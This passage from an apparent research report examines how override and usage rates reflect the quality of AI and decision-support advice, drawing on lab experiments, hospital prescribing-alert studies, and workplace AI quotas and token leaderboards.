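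*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* comes closer to varying pressure and quality together. In the experiment, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time, and some of them were accountable for their performance. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but among accountable students that difference disappeared, presumably because they made up for the aid's mistakes themselves. An overseer could not tell from their final errors which aid was worse, and would need a record of how often they departed from the aid.

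### Paying people to think for themselves

Checking takes effort, and a reviewer may sensibly decide that it isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a simple model. Suppose a person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort λ on working out the answer herself. She will accept the AI's answer if

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ / (γ + β)

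If avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth a tenth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own will accept advice that is right only 70% of the time, even if she knows both figures.

The researchers then tried to offset the effort with a bonus. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus a flat bonus of three pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned three pence plus a bonus of six pence, but only for images on which the AI was unsure. The maximum possible earnings were the same in all three groups.

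The table shows how often participants declined the AI's answer on images that people tend to classify better than the AI and on images where the AI does better.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People usually better | 77.9% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| AI usually better | 26.6% | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 51.3 | 14.3 | 39.2 |

The two rows resemble a catch rate and a needless-override rate, but they sort images by whether people or the AI tend to do better on them, not strictly by whether the AI was wrong. Without a bonus, participants were fairly selective about when they declined the AI's answer. The flat bonus made them decline it almost regardless of whether they could improve on it, and their accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. The targeted bonus preserved more of the difference between the two rows than the flat bonus did, and it raised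 accuracy to 65.3%.

Some participants also learned to collect the bonus without disagreeing. They chose to solve the image, then entered the answer the AI had just given them. Holstein and colleagues found a rate of such matching answers of 45% under the flat bonus and 17% without one. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since people who solve more images themselves will more often reach the AI's answer on their own. But several participants said they did it for the money. A log that counted every decision to solve as an override would have greatly overstated how often participants disagreed with the AI.

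### Being watched

Override rates can change without a financial incentive. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 people online to classify 50 blurred images each. For each image, they gave an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and could then switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average.

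Participants who expected a review switched to the AI's answer less often. Across all images, the share on which participants switched fell by 4.5 percentage points from 44%, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in the ordinary group kept their own answer about 21% of the time, and those expecting a review did so about 28% of the time. The override rate was a third higher, although the AI and the financial incentive were the same. Most of the extra overrides were needless. Almog estimates that participants rejected advice that was right 85% of the time in favour of their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

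Participants here seem to have worried about looking lazy or dependent. In a company that celebrates AI, people might worry about looking old-fashioned and accept too much of its advice. Almog considers both reactions plausible in principle. The effect may also differ between people, since in an exploratory analysis non-white participants accounted for the drop in AI use and white participants showed no response. If that holds elsewhere, differences between reviewers' override rates could partly reflect how much each reviewer minds being watched.

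### A drug warning that was hard to override

The most relevant experiment took place at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested an alert meant to discourage doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. Between August 2006 and February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. When a clinician in the first group tried to prescribe both drugs to the same patient, the ordering system blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The second group had the usual procedure, which Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, describes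 as an intervention by a pharmacist.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the near-block and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, so the override rates were 42.8% and 86.5%. The adjusted odds ratio for an override was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), which makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The high rate in the control group is unsurprising, since doctors routinely override drug warnings.

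Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, the warnings should have been justified about equally often in both groups, but the near-block still halved the override rate. A hospital that introduced the near-block without a control group and judged its warnings by their override rate would have concluded that the warnings had become much better.

The university's review board initially rejected the trial because it thought the near-block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. The board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the near-block group had gone without a drug they needed right away, two of them without warfarin and two without the antibiotic. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.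 The hospitals abandoned the near-block.

The near-block is a severe form of required justification, with no threat of punishment. As the threshold formula predicts, enough inconvenience can deter even an override that the patient needs. Some patients do need both drugs, and Brian Strom, who led the trial, gave HIV as an example. The researchers found the four delays because they were monitoring patients. The override rate would not have revealed them, since it had moved in the intended direction.

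The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about quality. The published response rates do not separate appropriate overrides from needless ones, so nobody can calculate how much of the drop of roughly 44 percentage points in overrides was beneficial. Also, a doctor who gave up at first but reordered the drug after half an hour counts as complying. The four delays are best treated as a minimum count of the overrides that should have happened sooner.

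### Students, short sessions and no jobs at stake

Apart from the clinicians in Philadelphia, the participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers. A wrong decision lost them a few pence or points. It affected no patients or jobseekers, and no manager would consider it at their next appraisal. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with AI in *Incentive-Tuning*. They found that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb without explaining the amount, and they warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as participants' main motive.

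This makes it hard to tell how large the effects would be in a workplace, or even whether the experiments overstate or understate them. An employee who could lose her job has far more reason to comply than a student who could lose two points. But she may also know her field well enough to spot mistakes that a student would miss, and feel a duty to the person affected. A session of five minutes or an hour leaves little time for habits to form, for colleagues to share what they learn or for staff to find ways round the rules. Participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* still found one within five minutes, so employees with a year to practise would probably find several.

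None of these experiments varied a usage mandate or an adherence target together with the quality of the system. The alarm experiments varied how often the system was right but did not pressure participants to agree with it. The drug trial and the video-call experiment varied that pressure but kept the system the same. The combat experiment varied accountability and reliability together, and the bonus experiment varied pay across images on which the AI was better or worse, but neither required people to use the system or rewarded them for agreeing with it.

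Researchers could test how adherence targets affect overrides with a simple experiment. They could give some clerks a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and others one that is wrong 15% of the time, and set an adherence target for half of each group. Clerks without a target should override the less accurate tool more often, and the researchers could measure how much of that difference remains among clerks with a target. Since they would know which recommendations were wrong, they could also measure the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that clerks override) and the needless-override rate (the share of correct ones they override). These rates would show whether the target made clerks more selective or just less likely to override any recommendation, right or wrong.

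## What override records show when people are free to disagree

Hospitals have produced much of the evidence on how people overrule computers in everyday work. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of rules. If it finds a possible problem, such as a recorded allergy, a risky combination of drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, it shows an alert. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, for example, the doctor could click "Erase Order" to accept the alert or "Override" to prescribe the drug anyway.

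Doctors need prescribing software to order drugs, so they can't avoid its alerts. But they can usually override an alert with a click and perhaps a short reason. Prescribing alerts therefore show how informative override rates can be when people must use a system but have no target for how often they follow its advice.

### How experts judge an override

Researchers ask experts to review a sample of cases to find out whether doctors were right to override. In a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, published research and their own experience. One consideration was whether the patient had taken the drug before and how they had reacted. Two pharmacists then read the patients' records independently and decided whether each override met the criteria. They discussed any disagreements,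 and a doctor decided the cases they could not settle.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides and found that experts mostly agreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agreed.

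The reasons doctors enter are less useful than an expert's reading of the record. The most common reasons in the review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports 177 different reasons at 10 sites, some of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. In many, the doctor promised a later step, such as a blood test, but still had to remember to order it. In others, the doctor passed responsibility to a colleague who often could not see the reason. In the last quarter of 2024, 73 pharmacists at one organisation overrode 93,010 alerts, about 1,270 each, and chose "Clinician Reviewed" as the reason for 89% of them.

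A more specific reason can help show whether an override was justified. In another intensive care study, few clinicians ever chose "Inaccurate warning" as their reason. When they did, experts agreed with 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts but none of the 15 overrides of interaction alerts.

### Similar override rates for good and bad alerts

Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and experts considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Much of the variation in appropriateness comes from the types of alert studied. The 29% is from a study of kidney alerts alone, and the 100% is for allergy alerts in outpatient clinics.

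One outpatient study in the review covered 157,483 alerts of several types, from about two million drug orders between 2009 and 2011. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 53% of the alerts, and experts judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, 78% and 77%. But experts judged only 12% of the kidney alert overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy alert overrides. Separate override rates for each type of alert would not have revealed this difference.

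Together, the override rate and the share of appropriate overrides put limits on the error rate. Suppose that a share a of the overrides is appropriate, and that an override is appropriate exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Then a·r is the share of all recommendations that were wrong and that someone overrode. The accepted recommendations, a share of 1 − r, could all be right or all be wrong. The error rate must therefore lie in this range:

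a·r ≤ e ≤ a·r + (1 − r)

The table applies this to the outpatient study, using the figures that Poly and colleagues give for each type of alert.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% | 71% to 94% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 48% to 63% |
| Drug unsuitable at the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 31% to 52% |
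| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 9% to 31% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 23% to 95% |

Allergy and kidney alerts have nearly equal override rates, but their ranges are far apart. Although the sample has too few overrides of each type to give precise percentages, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A hospital that wants fewer alerts should start with the allergy alerts. The kidney alerts were mostly right, so the hospital should find out why prescribers dismissed them.

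The formula treats an alert as advice not to prescribe the drug as ordered. But a doctor may rightly prescribe the drug anyway and order extra tests because of the alert. The alert was then still a useful warning, even though the advice not to prescribe was wrong.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) found a similar pattern at a teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years, including 73% of those about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate drugs and 2% for kidney alerts. The hospital had built its own software, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products. Poly and colleagues list the same study with an override rate of 46%, presumably because they included other types of alert. An override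 rate is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations it counts.

Even a single type of alert can include very different warnings. At Brigham and Women's, experts agreed with 82% of interaction-alert overrides. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covered a range of high-priority interactions. Clinicians overrode 87% of the alerts for the most severe interactions, but only 0.5% of those overrides were appropriate. By the formula above, at most about 13% of the alerts for these interactions could have been wrong.

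### Whether inappropriate overrides led to harm

The Brigham and Women's researchers tested whether expert verdicts on overrides were related to what happened to patients or merely reflected the guidelines. Clinicians in the six units overrode 88.5% of the alerts. The pharmacists assessed 2,448 overrides and considered 82% of them appropriate. Two other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, looked for injuries that the drug could have caused. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

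These patients were very ill, and 52 of the 56 injuries could have had another cause. The study also cannot prove that accepting the alerts would have prevented the injuries. But the large difference suggests that experts can tell a risky override from a harmless one by reading the record.

In the same data, more than 80% of the inappropriate overrides led to no injury that the researchers could find. A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert will therefore usually see no resulting harm, and may conclude that the alert was a false alarm instead of learning from the mistake.

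### Checking the accepted alerts too

Reviewing overrides works best for systems that people overrule most of the time. In the job centre where clerks overrode 7.75% of the algorithm's categories, about 39% of the overrides were right, so by the formula, the error rate could be anywhere between 3% and 95%. To narrow that range, the overseer has to check some of the categories that clerks accepted.

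Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues developed a framework in which experts judge separately whether the software was right to show an alert and whether the doctor responded appropriately. This gives four possible results. A success is a good alert with an appropriate response. Non-adherence is a good alert that the doctor wrongly disregards. A justifiable override is a bad alert that the doctor rightly rejects, and an unintended adverse consequence is a bad alert that leads the doctor to respond wrongly.

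McCoy's team tried the framework on alerts for patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. According to *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on the work, doctors at first overrode 400 of 487 alerts (82%), but experts considered only 20% of the alerts wrong. Treating the override rate as the error rate would have overstated the errors about fourfold.

The doctors changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. They had accepted only 87 alerts at first, so at least 141 of these changes followed an override. Many doctors evidently wanted to finish what they were doing, or wait for more information, before they changed the prescription, but the log recorded these delays as rejections. Experts considered 17% of the responses inappropriate.

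*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors overrode most of the system's alerts, yet 88% of the users who answered a survey rated it moderately to very useful. The paper gives the same explanation, that some doctors may have overridden an alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG.

### Logged acceptances that were really overrides

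Logs can also miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where alerts appeared as text beside the order and doctors did not have to respond. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, then sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records.

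Many doctors dropped the order when the alert appeared, then entered the same order again later. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours, which raised the number of overrides to 355. So at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances (85%) were really overrides.

The team sorted the alerts with McCoy's framework:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Unclear |
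|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | 13 (success) | 15 (non-adherence) | 0 |
| Alert was wrong | 340 (justifiable override) | 8 (unintended adverse consequence) | 6 |

The doctors overrode wrong alerts much more often than correct ones. They overrode 340 of the 354 wrong alerts, a catch rate of 96%, and 15 of the 28 correct ones, a needless-override rate of 54%.

Almost none of that selectivity is visible in the log, which shows overrides for 53% of the wrong alerts in the sample and 50% of the correct ones. The percentages mean little on their own, because the researchers deliberately drew similar numbers of logged overrides and acceptances. But the small gap between them means that whether the log showed an override was nearly unrelated to whether the alert was right. An overseer who relied on the log would have wrongly concluded that the doctors were choosing at random.

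These estimates have wide margins of error, since only 28 alerts were correct. The experts also agreed less than those in most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. But re-entered orders are recorded, and any hospital can look for them by searching for the same drug and patient over the following two days.

Repeated alerts distort the rate in the opposite direction. In a study of allergy alerts, clinicians overrode 77% of those they saw for the first time and 90% of repeats. If a doctor has already decided that a patient can safely take penicillin, each further alert adds an override that reflects the same decision. Counting only the first alert for each patient and drug would avoid this.

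Some researchers look at what clinicians do after an alert instead of what they click. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) counts a response only if the clinician did something substantive, such as placing an order or recording a diagnosis. Acknowledging, postponing or dismissing the alert counts as no response. This measure would still miss a doctor who dismisses the alert and changes the prescription an hour later.

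### When the software changes

Brigham and Women's replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product in 2015, which provides a rare test of how a system change affects the override rate. Its staff had made the old kidney alerts as specific as possible. In an earlier study there, intensive care clinicians overrode 74% of those alerts, and 27% of the overrides were appropriate. With the commercial software, they overrode 97%, and 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. About half of the new overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no alerts.

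By the formula above, between 20% and 46% of the old kidney alerts were wrong, compared with 85% to 88% of the new ones. The comparison is rough because the experts assessed only some of the new kinds of alert. Still, the override rate rose when the alerts got worse, as an overseer would hope. It started at 74%, so it had little room to rise and went up by only 23 percentage points, while the error rate must have risen by at least 39.

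Removing poor alerts does not necessarily lower the override rate by much. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview switched off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones, hoping that doctors would pay more attention to those that remained. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for orders with a single alert. Interaction alerts on these orders fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after it, but the override rate fell only from 97.9% to 96.1%.

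That small improvement may have come from removing the intermediate alerts rather than from doctors paying more attention. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same result. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21% to 18%, which also suggests that attention did not improve. The log could not show whether clinicians who erased an order later entered it again, so the true acceptance rates may have been lower.

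Acceptance rates can also change when doctors gain or lose the freedom to override. When a group of outpatient clinics moved to commercial software, acceptance of the most severe interaction alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. The 100% rate probably means that the old software did not let doctors override those alerts, in which case it is not evidence that they agreed with them.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

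Outside medicine, researchers can sometimes judge overrides by profits or working time instead of expert opinion. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer. Merchants there overrode 71% of a forecasting tool's recommendations, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.8%. The high override rate was therefore a poor guide to the tool's quality.

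The merchants' overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for products in decline. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants had information that it lacked. If the retailer grouped the overrides by product and compared each group with its results, it would see where to improve the tool and where to trust it.

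Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba also had information that the software lacked. An algorithm recommended a box size for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers sometimes fitted an order into a smaller box. At other times they chose a larger one, which researchers suspected was to save effort. The direction of an override can therefore help show whether workers were correcting the algorithm or making their own work easier.

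Researchers used Alibaba's records to identify orders for which workers were more likely than not to overrule the algorithm, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The shorter packing time suggests that at least some of the overrides had corrected real faults, whereas the fall in overrides alone could mean only that the new recommendations matched what workers already wanted.

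But people who are free to disagree may keep overriding a system even if it is good, and experience will not always correct this. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a decision-maker learns whether the machine was right only if she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational decision-maker never discovers how accurate the machine is and keeps overruling it some of the time.

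### Does the record describe the reviewer or the system?

Some evidence suggests that overrides mostly reflect who is reviewing, in which case an employer that suppresses them loses little information about quality. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. The 544 prescribers who saw 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who saw more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Those 40 received almost half of all the alerts, so a few people strongly influenced the overall rate.

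However, busy prescribers may treat different patients from other prescribers, and other studies found much smaller differences between reviewers. Over four days in one US hospital system, 461 doctors overrode 93% of their alerts. Override rates did not differ significantly between senior doctors and trainees or between public and academic hospitals, and doctors who saw more alerts were no more likely to override them. Each doctor saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, so individual override rates were very uncertain and the study could have missed some real differences.

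People who override often may have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Experts reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and considered 68% of the 496 appropriate. Disciplining these clinicians for disagreeing too often would mostly have punished sound decisions.

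The type of alert can matter far more than the person responding to it. In the Brigham and Women's study, intensive care clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. Experts assessed 21 overrides of the age alerts and agreed with three. Clinicians who dismissed every warning out of habit would have dismissed the age alerts too. Doctors also overrode 65% of alerts in a hospital where they first had to ask a pharmacist for a password, according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. They can't have done so absent-mindedly. However, the randomised trial in Philadelphia found that a severe enough obstacle does prevent many overrides.

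The overall override rate is still a poor measure of quality. Clinicians overrode about 90% of the alerts in Seoul, where nearly all the alerts were wrong, and about the same share in the most severe group of alerts that Edrees and colleagues studied, where the great majority were right. Most prescribing alerts also follow fixed rules that take little account of the individual patient, so these rates don't show how often people would override a newer AI system that is usually right.

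For such a system, the individual overrides would be more valuable than the rate, because an auditor could use them to find errors. In Seoul, 93% of all alerts and 96% of overridden alerts were wrong, so checking only overrides would have helped an auditor little. In the job centre, the algorithm is wrong in 5% of all cases but in 39% of the cases that clerks override. Among 2,000 jobseekers, an auditor who checked the overrides of clerks who are free to disagree would find 60 errors. If a penalty for wrong overrides made all the clerks more cautious, the auditor would find about six.

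## Usage logs from workplaces with AI quotas

Hospital software records what a doctor does with each alert, but a general-purpose AI assistant usually records nothing comparable, because an employee who dislikes its answer can ignore it. Employers that offer such assistants therefore tend to measure how much people use them, and some have set usage quotas.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company with an AI quota. On 1 March 2025, the company gave its non-production staff, about 5,000 people, an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to write a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 by hand. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had sent it a single query.

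On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if it happened repeatedly. The company counted only queries and set no target for how often employees followed the answers.

The share of people who had ever used the assistant then rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. About four in ten had still not sent a query after three months, despite the threat of a fine.

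Hardly anyone who used the assistant went far beyond the quota. Among employees who sent any queries in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. Many also waited until late in the month to meet the quota. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month, but 7% to 8% in the last few days.

A simple formula shows what the quota does to the count. If an employee would freely send u queries a month and complies with a quota of q, her recorded usage is:

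recorded usage = max(u, q)

Under a quota of 200 queries a month, someone who has no use for the assistant and someone who would send 150 queries by choice both record 200. The count still reflects differences in demand among people who want to use the assistant more than the quota requires, but this company had very few of them.

### Telling real queries from padding

Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. They had a language model sort all the queries into three groups: clearly work-related, generic or weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. The personal ones included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

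The model's input was each query with the employee's position, branch and department. The input did not include the date, the quota or the employee's sales, so these could not influence how the model classified the query. To check the results, three people independently classified 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's classifications closely matched those of the majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815. A second method, which measured how closely the wording of a query resembled descriptions of the company and the employee's role, led to similar conclusions.

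Under the quota of 200, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The true share of padding may well have been higher. An employee could avoid an exact match by changing one character, and the model had instructions to treat even a single technical term from the employee's field as clearly work-related. A sensible question asked only to reach 200 also looks like any other. Some repeats may have been attempts to get a better answer. Gong and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, even though the assistant stayed the same.

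### What happened when the quota fell

In July 2025, after staff complained about the burden, headquarters halved the quota to 100. It announced the change to branches in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 adopted the lower quota at once, eight did so later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December.

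This confusion let Gong and colleagues estimate the effect of the cut. They compared the change in usage after July in branches that had switched with the change over the same period in branches that had not. A before-and-after comparison alone would also have picked up anything else that changed over those months, such as holidays or growing familiarity with AI. If queries per employee had fallen by 40 in the branches that switched and by 11 in the others, for example, they would have attributed the difference of 29 to the lower quota.

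This method assumes that usage in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and several checks support that. The groups had followed similar trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier usage predicted when it would switch. Many employees in the branches that had not switched also kept sending about 200 queries, so they evidently still believed in the old quota.

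| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total queries fell by 30% of their average, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The change in other work-related queries was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 14 a month. When the researchers allowed each branch its own underlying trend, the estimated loss grew to 8.7, which was borderline significant. The cut may therefore have reduced some genuine use. Even so, queries about a specific product and a specific customer, problem or data set rose by 11.5 a month. These queries got the highest score for relevance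 to the employee's job.

The sales result is less certain than the usage results because it comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Gong and colleagues compared each salesperson's months with one another, allowing for company-wide changes, and found no significant relationship between total queries and sales, because the total combined two kinds of query with opposite relationships to sales. An extra 100 repeated or off-task queries went with sales about 2.5% lower, while an extra 100 other work-related queries went with sales about 1.8% higher.

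These correlations cannot explain the whole 7% rise in sales. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer padded queries, and the correlations imply that this would raise sales by less than 1%. Salespeople may have gained more from no longer rushing to fill the quota at the end of the month, when they could have been seeing customers. Or the 7% estimate may be too high.

### What the logs still revealed

An overseer would have learned little from the monthly totals alone under the first quota, except who had complied. She learned much more from the timing, repetition and content of the queries. These details probably stayed informative because the company did not reward or punish anyone for them. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were asking when it decided to lower the quota. If it had banned repeats, employees could have reworded their queries or had the assistant write a month's worth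 of plausible ones.

The lower quota also made the query count more useful. The cluster moved from 200 to 100, and 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries. But 25% now sent more than 110, compared with only 5% who sent more than 220 under the old quota. The share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31% to 18%. Under the formula, the count should now distinguish someone who would freely send 120 queries from someone who would send 180. A small cluster remained near 200, so some of the higher totals may have been habit.

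The quota led even employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate to pad their usage. When the quota fell, they sent about 53 fewer queries a month, and about 38 of the dropped queries were repeated or off-task. An overseer therefore could not have solved the problem by studying only these early users.

All this evidence comes from one company and one assistant, and it covers only the questions people asked. Gong and colleagues could not see whether employees used the answers. A work-related query suggests that someone thought the assistant might help, but the log entry would look the same if the answer were wrong. Repeated similar questions from people with no quota to fill are better evidence of quality, because those people presumably found earlier answers useful, though they may not have noticed errors.

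### Token leaderboards

Several American technology companies measured AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. In early 2026, using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing".

Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which listed the 250 heaviest AI users among the company's more than 85,000 employees and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts total usage at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per employee. That is far more than anyone could read, so AI agents working on their own presumably used most of the tokens.

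Agents make padding easier. An employee at the medical-device company had to enter each query, but an agent can use tokens for hours while its user does something else. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb an internal ranking called KiroRank. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage figures they treated as targets.

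Amazon and its employees disagree about how much pressure there was. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. Officially, token counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them. Mediaweek reports that another admitted to inflating their usage after being told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, Amazon responds that it does not require teams to use AI or measure performance by usage, and that employees created KiroRank as an unofficial trial.

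Both accounts could be true. A company can have a target for its developers as a whole without imposing one on any particular team, and employees may pad their usage only because they suspect their manager is watching. Staff beliefs about the consequences matter more than the written policy to an overseer interpreting usage data.

These reports rely heavily on anonymous employees. They show that padding happened at several large companies, but none includes an estimate of how much of the usage was padding. Gong and colleagues' 31% should not be applied to Amazon or Meta, where the tools and incentives were different.

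### The retreat from counting tokens

Meta's leaderboard came down after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June. Uber's chief technology officer said maximising token use had raised costs without necessarily making developers more productive, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

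Cost seems to have been the main reason. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), a consultant at Bain & Company says her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. A cap also distorts usage data. It hides differences among people who want to use the tool more than the cap allows, just as a quota hides differences among people who want to use it less than the quota requires. So if usage falls after an employer introduces a cap, the tool has not necessarily become less useful.

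Some employers still require staff to use a certain number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

Amazon has kept its usage figures but changed its advice on how to read them. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced revised guidelines for the company's software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Terkowitz, an Amazon vice-president, as calling counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. He still thinks they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That may be true when he compares engineers with one another, since people who do more work may also use more AI. But it wouldn't show that an engineer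 would get more done by using more tokens, and Gong and colleagues found no such link between total queries and sales.

Terkowitz recommends that managers ask people at the 10th percentile of AI use on their teams why they use it so little, and check whether the output of people at the 90th percentile has risen to match their use. He also recommends that engineers for whom the tools don't work document the reasons, and he calls such a result "a finding, not a failing". If engineers believe him, they have less reason to hide low usage, so it becomes informative again.

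### Acceptance rates for code

Coding assistants produce an acceptance rate, which is the share of suggested code that developers accept. It equals one minus the override rate, the share they reject.

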